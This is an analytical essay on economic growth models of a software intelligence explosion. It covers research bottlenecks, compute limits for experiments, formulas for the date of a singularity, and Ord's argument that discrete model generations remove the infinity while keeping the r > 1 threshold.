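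Let L be the fixed number of human researchers, N the amount of AI labour (counted in researchers), and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Let R be research output, the combined result of all the tasks, which replaces the number of researchers in Jones's law. At σ = 0.5, the tasks combine like the stages of a production line, where the times for each stage add up:

1/R = f²/N + (1 − f)²/L

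This assumes there is enough AI labour for humans to leave all the automated tasks to it.

If humans must still do 10% of the tasks, then f = 0.9. As N grows, the first term vanishes and R approaches a ceiling of L/0.1², or 100L, however much AI labour is added. One factor of ten comes from moving all the researchers to the tasks AI can't do, and the other from AI doing the rest in almost no time.

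Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves the general version. For any σ below 1, unlimited AI labour can raise research output no higher than

L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

He notes that calibrated models of AI-driven growth put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and he uses 0.61 himself, the value in Epoch AI's GATE simulation. The ceilings, as multiples of what the human researchers could do alone, are:

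| Tasks humans must still do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 367 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 | 10 billion |

The top row corresponds to the 13% threshold. At σ = 0.5, AI that does 13% of research tasks can raise research output by at most 32%, so it can't set off an explosion unless it learns more tasks.

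Jones's law shows why any fixed ceiling is fatal to an explosion. The growth rate of technology is now

growth rate = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Once R stops growing, only A^(−β) changes, and it shrinks for any positive β. Growth therefore eventually slows whether the returns to research, r, are 1.2 or 12.

However, the ceiling has little effect until AI labour far exceeds human labour. With f = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, ten times as much AI labour as human labour makes research output 11 times as high, the same as with no bottleneck. A hundred times as much makes it 55 times as high, and a thousand times as much makes it 93 times as high. At λ = 0.6, a hundredfold rise in research output multiplies the rate of progress by about 16. So a fixed bottleneck rules out an explosion but allows a large burst of progress.

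### When experiments are the scarce input

The scarce input need not be people. It can also be the computing power needed to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this case. They assume that AI can already replace every human researcher, so cognitive labour grows with software efficiency, while the computing power for experiments stays constant. Here σ measures how easily labour replaces experiments, for instance through more careful choice of which ones to run. In terms of r and β, their conditions are:

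| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Growth explodes if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, research can eventually grow through labour alone, without more experiments, and the original condition applies again. When σ is exactly 1, experiments keep a constant weight γ in research output, and growth in labour raises output only through the remaining weight, 1 − γ. So r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about 1.67 if γ is 0.4, for example. Forethought's central range for r already includes a discount of this kind.

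When σ is below 1, the experiments limit how high research output can go. Growth can then explode only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a constant human staff would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their research budgets between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. A company that minimises costs buys relatively more of whatever gets cheaper. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff and the company raises its ratio of compute to staff by about 20%, σ is about 2. They regressed this ratio on relative prices, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, and got a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

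They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current model, so they divided research compute by the compute used for training. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

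The opposite results come from the same spending pattern. Over the decade, the companies shifted their research budgets from wages to compute. Each unit of compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so the shift looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive. If the price of compute is measured per experiment, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on the input whose price was rising, as buyers do when they have no substitute.

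Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The raw-compute version has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the answer, and it did. Both estimates also rely on a single press report, which put OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute at one to three in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, so the second regression can only pick up changes in headcount. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

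### Two returns instead of one

Whitfill and Wu start from full automation, and the ceiling in the first table assumes that AI's share of the tasks never changes. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, models the case in between, where AI learns more tasks as it improves, so the ceiling rises.

Tadepalli starts by objecting to Jones's law, under which enough weak researchers can match any strong one. He thinks it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to copies of an AI system. In his model, more copies do not help with a task that AI cannot yet do.

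A rise in the technology level A therefore has two separate effects. It makes AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do, which increases AI labour on the same chips:

N = constant · A^η

It also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do:

1 − f = A^(−μ)

So a 1% gain in technology raises AI labour by η percent and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent. Substituting the second equation into the formula for the ceiling gives a ceiling of

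L · A^(μ/(1−σ))

Research output can't exceed this, and it can't exceed the total labour supply, L + N, either. In the long run it grows in line with whichever limit grows more slowly, so it is proportional either to A^η or to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Putting that into Jones's law makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A raised to the smaller of λη − β and λμ/(1−σ) − β. Growth explodes only if both exponents are positive, which gives two requirements:

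efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The smaller of the two determines the long-run behavior. If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal r, so the original condition becomes one of the two parts of the new one.

The earlier example of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, with η = 1, has efficiency returns of 1.2. If σ is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, each doubling of technology removes 19% of the remaining human-only tasks, and the capability returns are 0.72. In the long run, the growth rate then falls by about 9% with each doubling. If μ is 0.6 instead, each doubling removes 34% of those tasks, and the capability returns are 1.44. Efficiency is now the tighter limit, so the growth rate rises by 7% with each doubling, as it did in the single loop.

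Efficiency gains alone can't make growth explode if the share of research tasks AI can do has a fixed ceiling. AI becomes ever faster at the tasks it can do, but the pace of research comes to depend on the tasks it can't. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the economy.

Capability gains alone cannot sustain exponential growth, because they don't increase the number of AI researchers. If AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the fixed stock of chips still runs the same number of researchers, now spread over more kinds of work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, had already found this pattern for the economy as a whole. When σ is below 1, automation concentrates people on fewer tasks but spreads machines more thinly. An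 economy can respond by investing in more machines, but a software loop has to get the extra labour from efficiency.

In this model, a lower σ means automation must proceed faster for growth to explode, but an explosion remains possible. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of technology must automate at least 20% of the remaining human-only tasks at σ = 0.61, 25% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 0. The bottleneck is most severe at σ = 0, where research moves only as fast as its slowest task. The human share, A^(−μ), approaches zero without reaching it, so an explosion does not require full automation at any date, provided that this share keeps shrinking fast enough.

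### How fast automation has to be

Tadepalli's condition covers software running on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues model a wider network, in which growth still explodes despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Tadepalli treats the speed of automation in that model as the counterpart of capability growth in his own.

In the ceiling formula, a 1% fall in the human-only share raises the ceiling by 1/(1−σ) percent. For the ceiling to keep up with AI labour, the human-only share must therefore shrink at least (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labour grows. At σ = 0.5, the share has to fall by about 18% a year if AI labour grows by 50% a year, and by 65% if AI labour grows eightfold in a year. When every sector meets this requirement, the bottleneck no longer limits growth, and each automation share in the network condition approaches 1. With the parameter values of Davidson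 and colleagues, the sum then approaches 7.53, far above the threshold of 1.

A steady pace of automation is not enough to make growth explode. Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year, and growth settles at a constant exponential rate. Nearly every task ends up automated, yet workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. An explosion requires automation to speed up as AI labour grows. This happens in Tadepalli's model because the human-only share depends on the level of technology rather than on how much time has passed.

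That dependence is an assumption, and changing it can change the long-run answer. Aghion and colleagues describe two opposing effects, in which new tasks are automated while the old ones become less important, and they conclude that economists don't know enough about automation to say which effect is stronger. A simulation has the same problem because it also needs a rule for how automation spreads. If that rule is as simple as Tadepalli's, the long-run result can be worked out by hand.

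A simulation of the same equations does show the transient, which can be long. Take the failing case above, with efficiency returns of 1.2 and capability returns of 0.72. Suppose that at the start humans do 10% of the tasks and AI labour is ten times human labour. AI labour is then the tighter limit, and growth accelerates as if there were no bottleneck. Calculating the growth rate doubling by doubling gives:

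| Doublings of software efficiency | Share of tasks left to humans | Growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.08 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 1.14 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.53 |

The growth rate rises until software has become more than a hundred times as efficient, then falls. This is the reverse of the two-sector transient, in which growth slowed before it exploded. The long-run formula is correct here, but someone relying on it alone would expect growth to slow from the start.

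### The case for weak links

The strongest evidence that bottlenecks will limit growth is that they always have. As mechanisation made agriculture and manufacturing vastly more productive, their shares of the economy shrank, so further gains there added less and less to overall growth. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

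*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the hard-to-improve tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of these weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model to US data with σ below 1, in line with a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. In their model, if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then, because better machines on a fixed set of tasks quickly reach the ceiling.

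Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the future lets automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. These figures are preliminary, and they rely on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks became automated in each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic."

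The reply is that this evidence supports a ceiling but doesn't show that the ceiling is fixed. If 87% of productivity growth came from machines taking on new tasks, the ceiling has risen a long way in the past. Jones and Tonetti have σ below 1 in both of their calibrations, but growth explodes in one and stays near ordinary rates in the other because they differ in how fast automation and machines improve. By Tadepalli's own estimates, the capability returns in AI research are higher than the efficiency returns, so the human tasks are probably not the tightest constraint.

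It is also unclear how well estimates of σ from the wider economy apply to AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute ran short. Epoch says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it relies on estimates from other parts of the economy, which are often below 1. That is a reasonable starting point, but AI research may involve a narrower range of tasks than an economy that includes construction and health care.

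The reply is weakest on the last few tasks. Tadepalli's μ is constant, so AI removes the final 1% of human tasks as readily as it removed the first. If some tasks always stay with humans, because the law requires a human signature or nobody trusts an AI's judgement on them, the human-only share has a floor and growth cannot explode. The floor may matter less than it seems, because even at 1%, research output could still rise 10,000-fold if σ = 0.5, which would multiply the rate of progress by about 250 if λ = 0.6. For anyone worried about the next decade, how far progress can speed up matters more than whether there is a limit.

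### One stock of chips, several uses

Neither Tadepalli's formula nor the one from Whitfill and Wu covers all the ways AI research uses computing power. Chips train new models, run experiments and run the AI researchers themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats a shortage of chips for any of these uses as a separate reason why better AI might do less to speed up research. Tadepalli models only the chips that run AI researchers, and he says his model leaves out experiments, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu include experiments but assume AI can already do all the thinking.

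Moving chips from one use to another changes when a bottleneck begins to bind, but it does not change the long-run condition because the allocation, like the saving rate in the network model, does not change the exponents. If a quarter of a company's chips run experiments, moving the rest over would quadruple the number of experiments once, and then the number would be fixed again. A modeller would probably have to run a simulation to find out how long a better allocation could delay the bottleneck.

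The long-run condition could change if better software also increases the number of experiments. In the version that Whitfill and Wu base on raw computing power, software progress multiplies the AI researchers but not the experiments. But a more efficient training method lets the same chips train more test models. If labour and experiments both grow in proportion to A, research output does too, and the condition returns to r > 1 for any value of σ.

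This way around the bottleneck fails in Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, where every experiment has to be about as large as the latest model. A better algorithm improves the test model and the latest model equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments that fit on the chips stays the same. Whitfill and Wu do allow researchers to learn from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can do a thousand times as many. But this is again a one-off gain, unless AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

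The algebra behind Tadepalli's condition extends to this bottleneck. Let ε be the percentage by which the number of useful experiments rises when technology improves by 1%. If experiments and labour are complements, research output in the long run follows whichever grows more slowly, and an explosion needs a third ratio to exceed 1 as well:

experiment returns: λε/β > 1

If the computing power needed per experiment falls as fast as that needed per unit of AI labour, ε equals η and the efficiency requirement does not change. If experiments must always match the latest model in size, ε is 0 and no explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion could not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest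 training runs grow, but nobody has established whether they do.

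## How much about speed and size can be derived without a simulation?

An explosion condition does not determine when growth explodes, how fast AI improves before then, or how far growth goes. For the single software loop, the equation behind r > 1 can be solved exactly, giving short formulas for the date and the speed. The solution does not give how far growth goes, because nothing in the equation stops it, so a modeller has to add a limit.

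### The date of the singularity

Let g be the growth rate of software and g0 its value at the moment AI takes over all the research. In the single loop g is proportional to A^(λ−β), so every 1% gain in software changes g by (λ − β) percent. Those gains arrive at the rate g, and therefore

dg/dt = (λ − β) · g²

Since λ − β equals β(r − 1), this means that 1/g falls by β(r − 1) every year. The growth rate becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero. Starting from 1/g0, that takes

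T = 1/(β(r − 1) · g0)

years. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the same formula, with ε standing for β(r − 1).

The growth rate here is a continuous one. Software that triples every year has a g0 of ln 3, or about 1.1, and with that start the years until the singularity are:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.05 | 18 | 36 | 73 |
| r = 1.2 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 18 |
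| r = 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Every cell satisfies the explosion condition, yet the dates run from eleven months to 73 years. At r = 1.2, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the singularity from 9 years away to 18. Forecasters can't get a date from the method of Bloom and colleagues alone, because it yields r but not λ or β separately, and calculating the date also requires one of them.

Near the threshold, the condition is almost useless for predicting dates. Ord's table of growth paths includes exponents of 0.999 and 1.001 on A in the loop equation. With 0.999, technology eventually grows as the thousandth power of time, while with 1.001 it goes to infinity at a finite date, about 910 years away if g0 is 1.1.

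The solution also gives the whole path up to the singularity. After t years, software has improved by a factor of

(1 − t/T)^(−1/(λ−β))

If λ − β is 0.1, software is about a thousand times better when half the time to the singularity has passed and ten billion times better when 90% has passed. If λ − β is 1, the factors are only 2 and 10. A weakly explosive loop takes longer to reach infinity, but software improves enormously long before then, and growth looks exponential for much of that time.

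A date can be estimated with a short sum, as one published example shows. Chan and colleagues, whose calculation Li and colleagues examine, assume that software first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They add up nine doublings and get 17 months. The infinite series adds up to about 19 months, so all the doublings after the ninth take less than two months together.

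Even here, the result depends on what "4.5 months" means. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the smooth equation puts the singularity at 19 months. Li and colleagues usually treat 4.5 months as the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate. Because growth is already accelerating, the first doubling then takes 3.9 months and the singularity comes after 16.7 months. If "4.5 months" is read as a growth rate of 1/4.5 per month, the singularity comes after 11.5 months.

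The exponents matter more. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.43, and the 16.7 months would become 39 months.

The formula also assumes that the exponents hold until T, but Li and colleagues recall a well-known case in which they did not. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade of their paper. Ord shows that growth cannot become singular unless the loop's generation time rapidly approaches zero.

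### How much chance alone spreads the date

In the equation, progress is smooth, but Li and colleagues model it as separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies software by a fixed factor, and better software makes the next idea arrive sooner on average. They prove that this randomness does not change the threshold, so growth still explodes with certainty if r is above 1 and never explodes otherwise. Their model gives a probability distribution for the date of the explosion instead of a single date, and they derive an exact formula for that distribution. The paper includes a Monte Carlo histogram only to illustrate the formula.

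How wide the distribution is depends on how large the ideas are. Suppose each idea shortens the expected wait for the next one by a factor q. The standard deviation of the date, as a fraction of its mean, is then

√((1 − q)/(1 + q))

In the example with a first doubling of 4.5 months, q is 0.76 if each idea doubles software. The time to explosion then has a mean of 19 months and a standard deviation of 37% of the mean. One history in twenty explodes within 10 months, and one in twenty takes longer than 32. If each idea improves software by only 5%, the standard deviation drops to about 10% of the mean, because many small delays average out better than a few large ones.

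If the parameters are known and constant, watching the process doesn't reduce the relative uncertainty about the time remaining, because that time always has the same distribution when measured in current doubling times. For doubling-sized ideas, the expected remaining time is 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling at every stage of growth. Li and colleagues apply this to a response that takes twelve months to prepare. To be 95% sure of having it in place before the singularity, someone has to start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that point has already passed when AI takes over the research. They present these figures as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts.

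### A fizzle that outruns an explosion

For the next year or two, the explosion condition can point the wrong way. Take β = 1 and software that triples every year today. In one scenario r is 0.8, so the loop fizzles, but the arrival of automated researchers makes software progress ten times as fast at once. In the other, r is 1.2 and automation brings no initial speed-up at all. Measured in years of software progress at today's pace, the amount achieved after t years is

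−ln(1 − β(r − 1) · g0 · t) / (β(r − 1) · ln 3)

where g0 is ln 3 times the initial speed-up. The formula gives:

| Years since full automation | Fizzle, r = 0.8, tenfold speed-up | Explosion, r = 1.2, no speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 4.5 | 10.9 | 20.4 |

In the first year, the fizzle brings 5.3 years of progress and the explosion brings 1.1. The explosion takes 4.1 years to catch up in total progress, which is less than six months before its singularity. By then the fizzle has slowed to today's pace, and the explosion is ten times as fast.

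The result also holds at β = 0.5, where the fizzle produces 6.7 years of progress in the first year and the explosion still produces 1.1. A tenfold speed-up doesn't require unusual assumptions either. At λ = 0.8, it takes about 18 times as much research output, and the bottleneck calculation for σ = 0.5 gives up to 100 times as much when humans still do a tenth of the tasks. A government planning for the first year after automation therefore needs an estimate of the initial speed-up at least as much as an estimate of r.

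### Ceilings on software progress

Li and colleagues show that the singularity, which they call "a property of the idealised power law", disappears if the rate at which ideas arrive levels off as software improves. The size of an explosion depends on how much better the best possible software is than today's, and no feedback equation contains that number.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use three main inputs: how far software is from its limits, the returns to software research (r), and how much software progress initially speeds up once AI does the research. They keep computing power fixed and let r fall as software nears its limits. Because all three inputs are uncertain, they run the model many times with values drawn from ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than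 three years of AI progress into one.

Their unit is a year of AI progress from all causes at recent rates. Software accounts for roughly half of that and growing computing power for the rest, so with fixed chips, three years of progress means about six years' worth of software progress. The formula from the previous example can be turned round to find the initial speed-up that would deliver this much in the first year, if β is 0.5 and the ceiling is too far away to matter:

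| r | Initial speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 times |
| 0.8 | 8.5 times |
| 1 | 6 times |
| 1.2 | 4.4 times |
| 2 | 1.8 times |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 changes the required speed-up only by a factor of two, even though long-run growth goes from fizzling out to exploding. So a probability like 60% depends heavily on the range chosen for the initial speed-up, and only extreme values of r can outweigh it.

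A ceiling changes the first-year figures a great deal when r is above 1, and so does the way in which software approaches it. Suppose software can become at most a trillion times as efficient as at the start, which is 25 years' worth of tripling. One could let growth follow the power law until it hits the ceiling and then stop dead. Or r could fall gradually, by the same amount with each doubling, from its starting value to zero at the ceiling. With a starting β of 0.5, a constant λ and a tenfold initial speed-up, the years of software progress in the first year are:

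| Ceiling | r = 0.8 at the start | r = 1.2 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | infinite, after 11 months |
| A trillionfold, with a sudden stop | 6.7 | 25, after 10 months |
| A trillionfold, with r falling gradually | 5.9 | 10.4 |

The gradual version drops so much because growth stops accelerating once r falls to 1, which happens early. If r falls linearly from r0 to zero, it reaches 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r0 of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. For r0 = 1.2, that is one sixth of the doublings, by which point software has improved a hundredfold but its growth rate has risen by only 28%. For r0 = 2, it is half of the doublings, a millionfold improvement.

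The straight line is an assumption, because nobody knows how returns fall as software nears its limits. A sharper or flatter decline would give a different figure. But once modellers have chosen a shape, they can calculate the answer with one integral, without a simulation.

Estimates of the ceiling are weak. For gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain, Davidson and Houlden asked various people to name ways software could still improve and guess the size of each gain, then had others review the results. One of the two later agreed, in the comments below the post, that the uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the range in their Monte Carlo runs. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.

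An error in the ceiling has a limited effect on the estimate for the first year. In the gradual version with r starting at 1.2, that year contains 7.5 years of progress if the ceiling is a millionfold improvement and 12.5 if it is a billion billionfold. But an error in the ceiling carries over in full to the total size of the explosion.

### The dates in the network simulation

With several feedback loops the date is harder to get. Davidson and colleagues simulate their innovation network from a start that matches recent trends in AI progress. Their simulated dates can be set beside the sum in the network condition, which has to exceed 1 for growth to explode:

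| Share of tasks AI does | Sum | Years to the singularity in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.75 | none |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

These dates come from the paper's figure caption. The main text swaps the 15% and 20% cases, which must be a mistake, because more automation strengthens every loop.

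The condition correctly separates the explosive cases from the non-explosive one, but it does not show which explosive case reaches a singularity sooner. With 20% automation everywhere, the sum exceeds the threshold by more than it does with full automation of software research, yet the singularity comes three years later.

A date formula exists for the network too, once the growth rates of its sectors have settled into fixed proportions. If X is the sum, G0 the starting growth rate of AI labour and the human workforce is constant, the equations give

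T = W/((X − 1) · G0)

W measures how sluggishly the sectors respond:

W = 1/β_S + 1/β_H + (1 + 1/β_A)/(1 − α)

With a single software loop, W is 1/β and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With the returns that Davidson and colleagues use, and λ = 1 in every sector, W is 8.2. More than half of that comes from chips, whose low β makes their growth rate slow to change. If AI labour starts growing at a continuous rate of 2, about sevenfold a year, the formula puts the singularity 32 years away at 15% automation, 8 years at 20%, and 13 years with all software research automated and 5% automation elsewhere. So from equal and settled starting points, the scenario with the larger margin does reach the singularity sooner.

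At the real starting point, growth has not settled into a steady pattern, because software is improving much faster than chips. Suppose software grows at a rate of 1.1 a year and AI labour at 2. If AI does a fifth of software research, the growth of AI labour pushes software's growth rate up by 0.2 × 2 = 40% a year, while diminishing returns push it down by 110%. The rapid early progress in software soon fades, and the explosion has to wait for chips and investment to build up. If AI does all of software research, the upward push is 200% a year, so software's already high growth rate keeps climbing. This is probably why the case with the smaller margin explodes first, which can't be seen from the formula alone.

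The date of the singularity depends on the sectors' starting growth rates, even when two sectors have the same parameters. In the earlier example, both values of β are 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.6. If each sector starts out growing at 25% a year, the singularity comes after 40 years. If one starts at 40% and the other at 10%, it comes after about 49. The equations for two sectors still reduce to an integral that one can work out by hand. When software, chips, general technology and a stock of machines are all changing at once, simulation is the sensible way to get a date.

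In the 10% case, growth never explodes, but simulated output still doubles every year. That is far above the 27% a year that the long-run formula gives for AI labour at this level of automation when the human workforce grows by 1% a year. The most likely explanation is that the fast start takes a long time to wear off. Doubling every year would transform the world economy within a decade, even without crossing the threshold for explosive growth.

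### Where numerical solution is needed

Modellers often mention growing computing power as a reason to simulate. Steady growth doesn't require it. If the chips available for research increase at a constant continuous rate n, and T is the time to the singularity with a fixed stock, the new time is

ln(1 + λ · n · T)/(λ · n)

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, T was 9.1 years. If computing power doubles every year, T falls to 3.8 years. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the same doubling reduces T from 18 years to 7.5.

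Investment is more difficult, because the stock of chips responds to progress in AI. The network equations cover the case where people always invest the same share of output. But companies decide how much to spend on chips by what they expect to earn from them, so today's spending depends on the whole future path of AI, which in turn depends on today's spending. A modeller has to search for a consistent path, usually by guessing one, computing the spending it would justify, and correcting the guess until it stops changing. Limits on how fast chip factories can expand complicate the search, since they may bind in some years and not in others.

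When automation shares change over time, Tadepalli's rule still allows a long-run condition but gives no date, because neither the early formula nor the long-run one fits while the bottleneck is starting to limit growth. If both the spread of automation and the quality of machines follow historical data, as in the work of Jones and Tonetti, finding how long the remaining human tasks hold growth back requires a numerical simulation. In a summary of their research by Markus' Academy, a webinar series at Princeton, AI produces explosive growth only after a delay of 75 years. The fast calibration in their paper puts the singularity around 2060, and a long-run condition does not distinguish between the two results.

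## Does the condition hold when progress comes in discrete generations?

The date formulas for the software loop assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but real improvements arrive in steps, as companies train and deploy new models. The main challenge to the standard formula is Ord's August 2026 analysis of an intelligence explosion with such steps. He found that r > 1 then gives a singularity only if the time between steps keeps shrinking, quickly enough and with no minimum.

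### What infinity requires in continuous time

Under Ord's test, a continuous loop dA/dt = f(A) has a singularity if and only if the integral of 1/f(A) is finite. The integral is finite for any software loop with r > 1. It is infinite for f(A) = A · log A, so growth accelerates forever without a singularity.

A small change in the formula for A's growth rate can determine whether A reaches infinity in finite time. Multiplying A · log A by log(log A) gives triple-exponential growth, which stays finite at any given time, but with a rate of A · (log A)², A reaches infinity in finite time.

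If A starts at 2.72 (the number e), all the laws below begin with nearly the same growth rate. The time each one takes to reach a given level is:

| dA/dt | A million | A trillion | 10^100 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 12.8 | 26.6 | 229 | never |
| A^1.1 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| A · log A | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 | never |
| A · (log A)² | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 |

Growth at a rate of A^1.1 has a singularity. Growth at a rate of A · log A has none, yet it reaches 10^100 in 60% of the time that A^1.1 takes, and it stays ahead until A has about 3,700 digits. We therefore can't infer much about the first trillionfold of improvement from whether the integral is finite.

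### Generation time

Now let progress come in separate turns of the loop. If A_n is the level after n turns, each turn gives

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Each generation adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite after any finite number of generations, however steep f is. A can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many generations happen before then, so the time each generation takes must shrink towards zero.

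Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A_n grows without bound. Ord uses two extreme loops to illustrate that neither condition is enough on its own.

In one loop, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and passes 10^600 on the fourth turn, after about 2.1 units of time. But the turn times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the other loop, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 101 units of time, although A takes about 63 units just to reach 100.

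A more natural example is a toy sequence that Ord takes from Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the work behind Moore's law, so that every doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take a total of four years. This singularity is consistent with Ord's theorem because the generation time halves with each doubling. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the machines don't have to double in speed each time. A singularity still occurs if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

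Any minimum generation time removes the singularity. Suppose no generation of chips can take less than three months. The first four doublings then take 3.75 years, and after that computing speed doubles every quarter, a sixteenfold gain each year. At year four, where the original sequence becomes infinite, speed has risen 32-fold. By year ten it has risen about 500 million-fold.

Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. One cycle of the loops that could improve AI might take decades (developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips), months (improving pretraining) or seconds (rewriting the software scaffold around a model). The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops also complete cycles.

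Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much A grows each turn. For example, the doubling time is the same whether A doubles in a one-second turn or quadruples in a two-second turn. If the gains per turn grow fast enough, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, and there is no singularity. Forecasts that shorten each doubling by a fixed percentage, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore imply a singularity that the underlying loop may not be able to produce.

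### What is left of r > 1

Ord expects an explosion to start with exponential progress at the speed of human research. Growth would then accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as A nears some ceiling.

The fast exponential in the middle depends on Ord's assumption that each generation multiplies A by the same factor. Under Jones's law with r above 1, the factor would increase, because each generation has more AI labour than the last. Growth would then keep accelerating even with the generation time fixed at its minimum. Ord allows for such variants, and they matter for the standard formula because r still determines the outcome in them.

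Li and colleagues prove this for a version of the software loop with a fixed delay D between finding an improvement and using it in research:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · A(t−D)^λ

The difficulty of research depends on today's technology, A(t), but the available labour depends on the technology of D years ago. Writing B for A^β turns this into

dB/dt = C · B(t−D)^r

where C is a constant. B is finite at every date, for any r. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of B eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D, so growth is doubly exponential. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. At r = 1 the same equation gives steady exponential growth, and below 1 it gives growth slower than any exponential. The delay takes away the infinity and leaves the threshold where it was.

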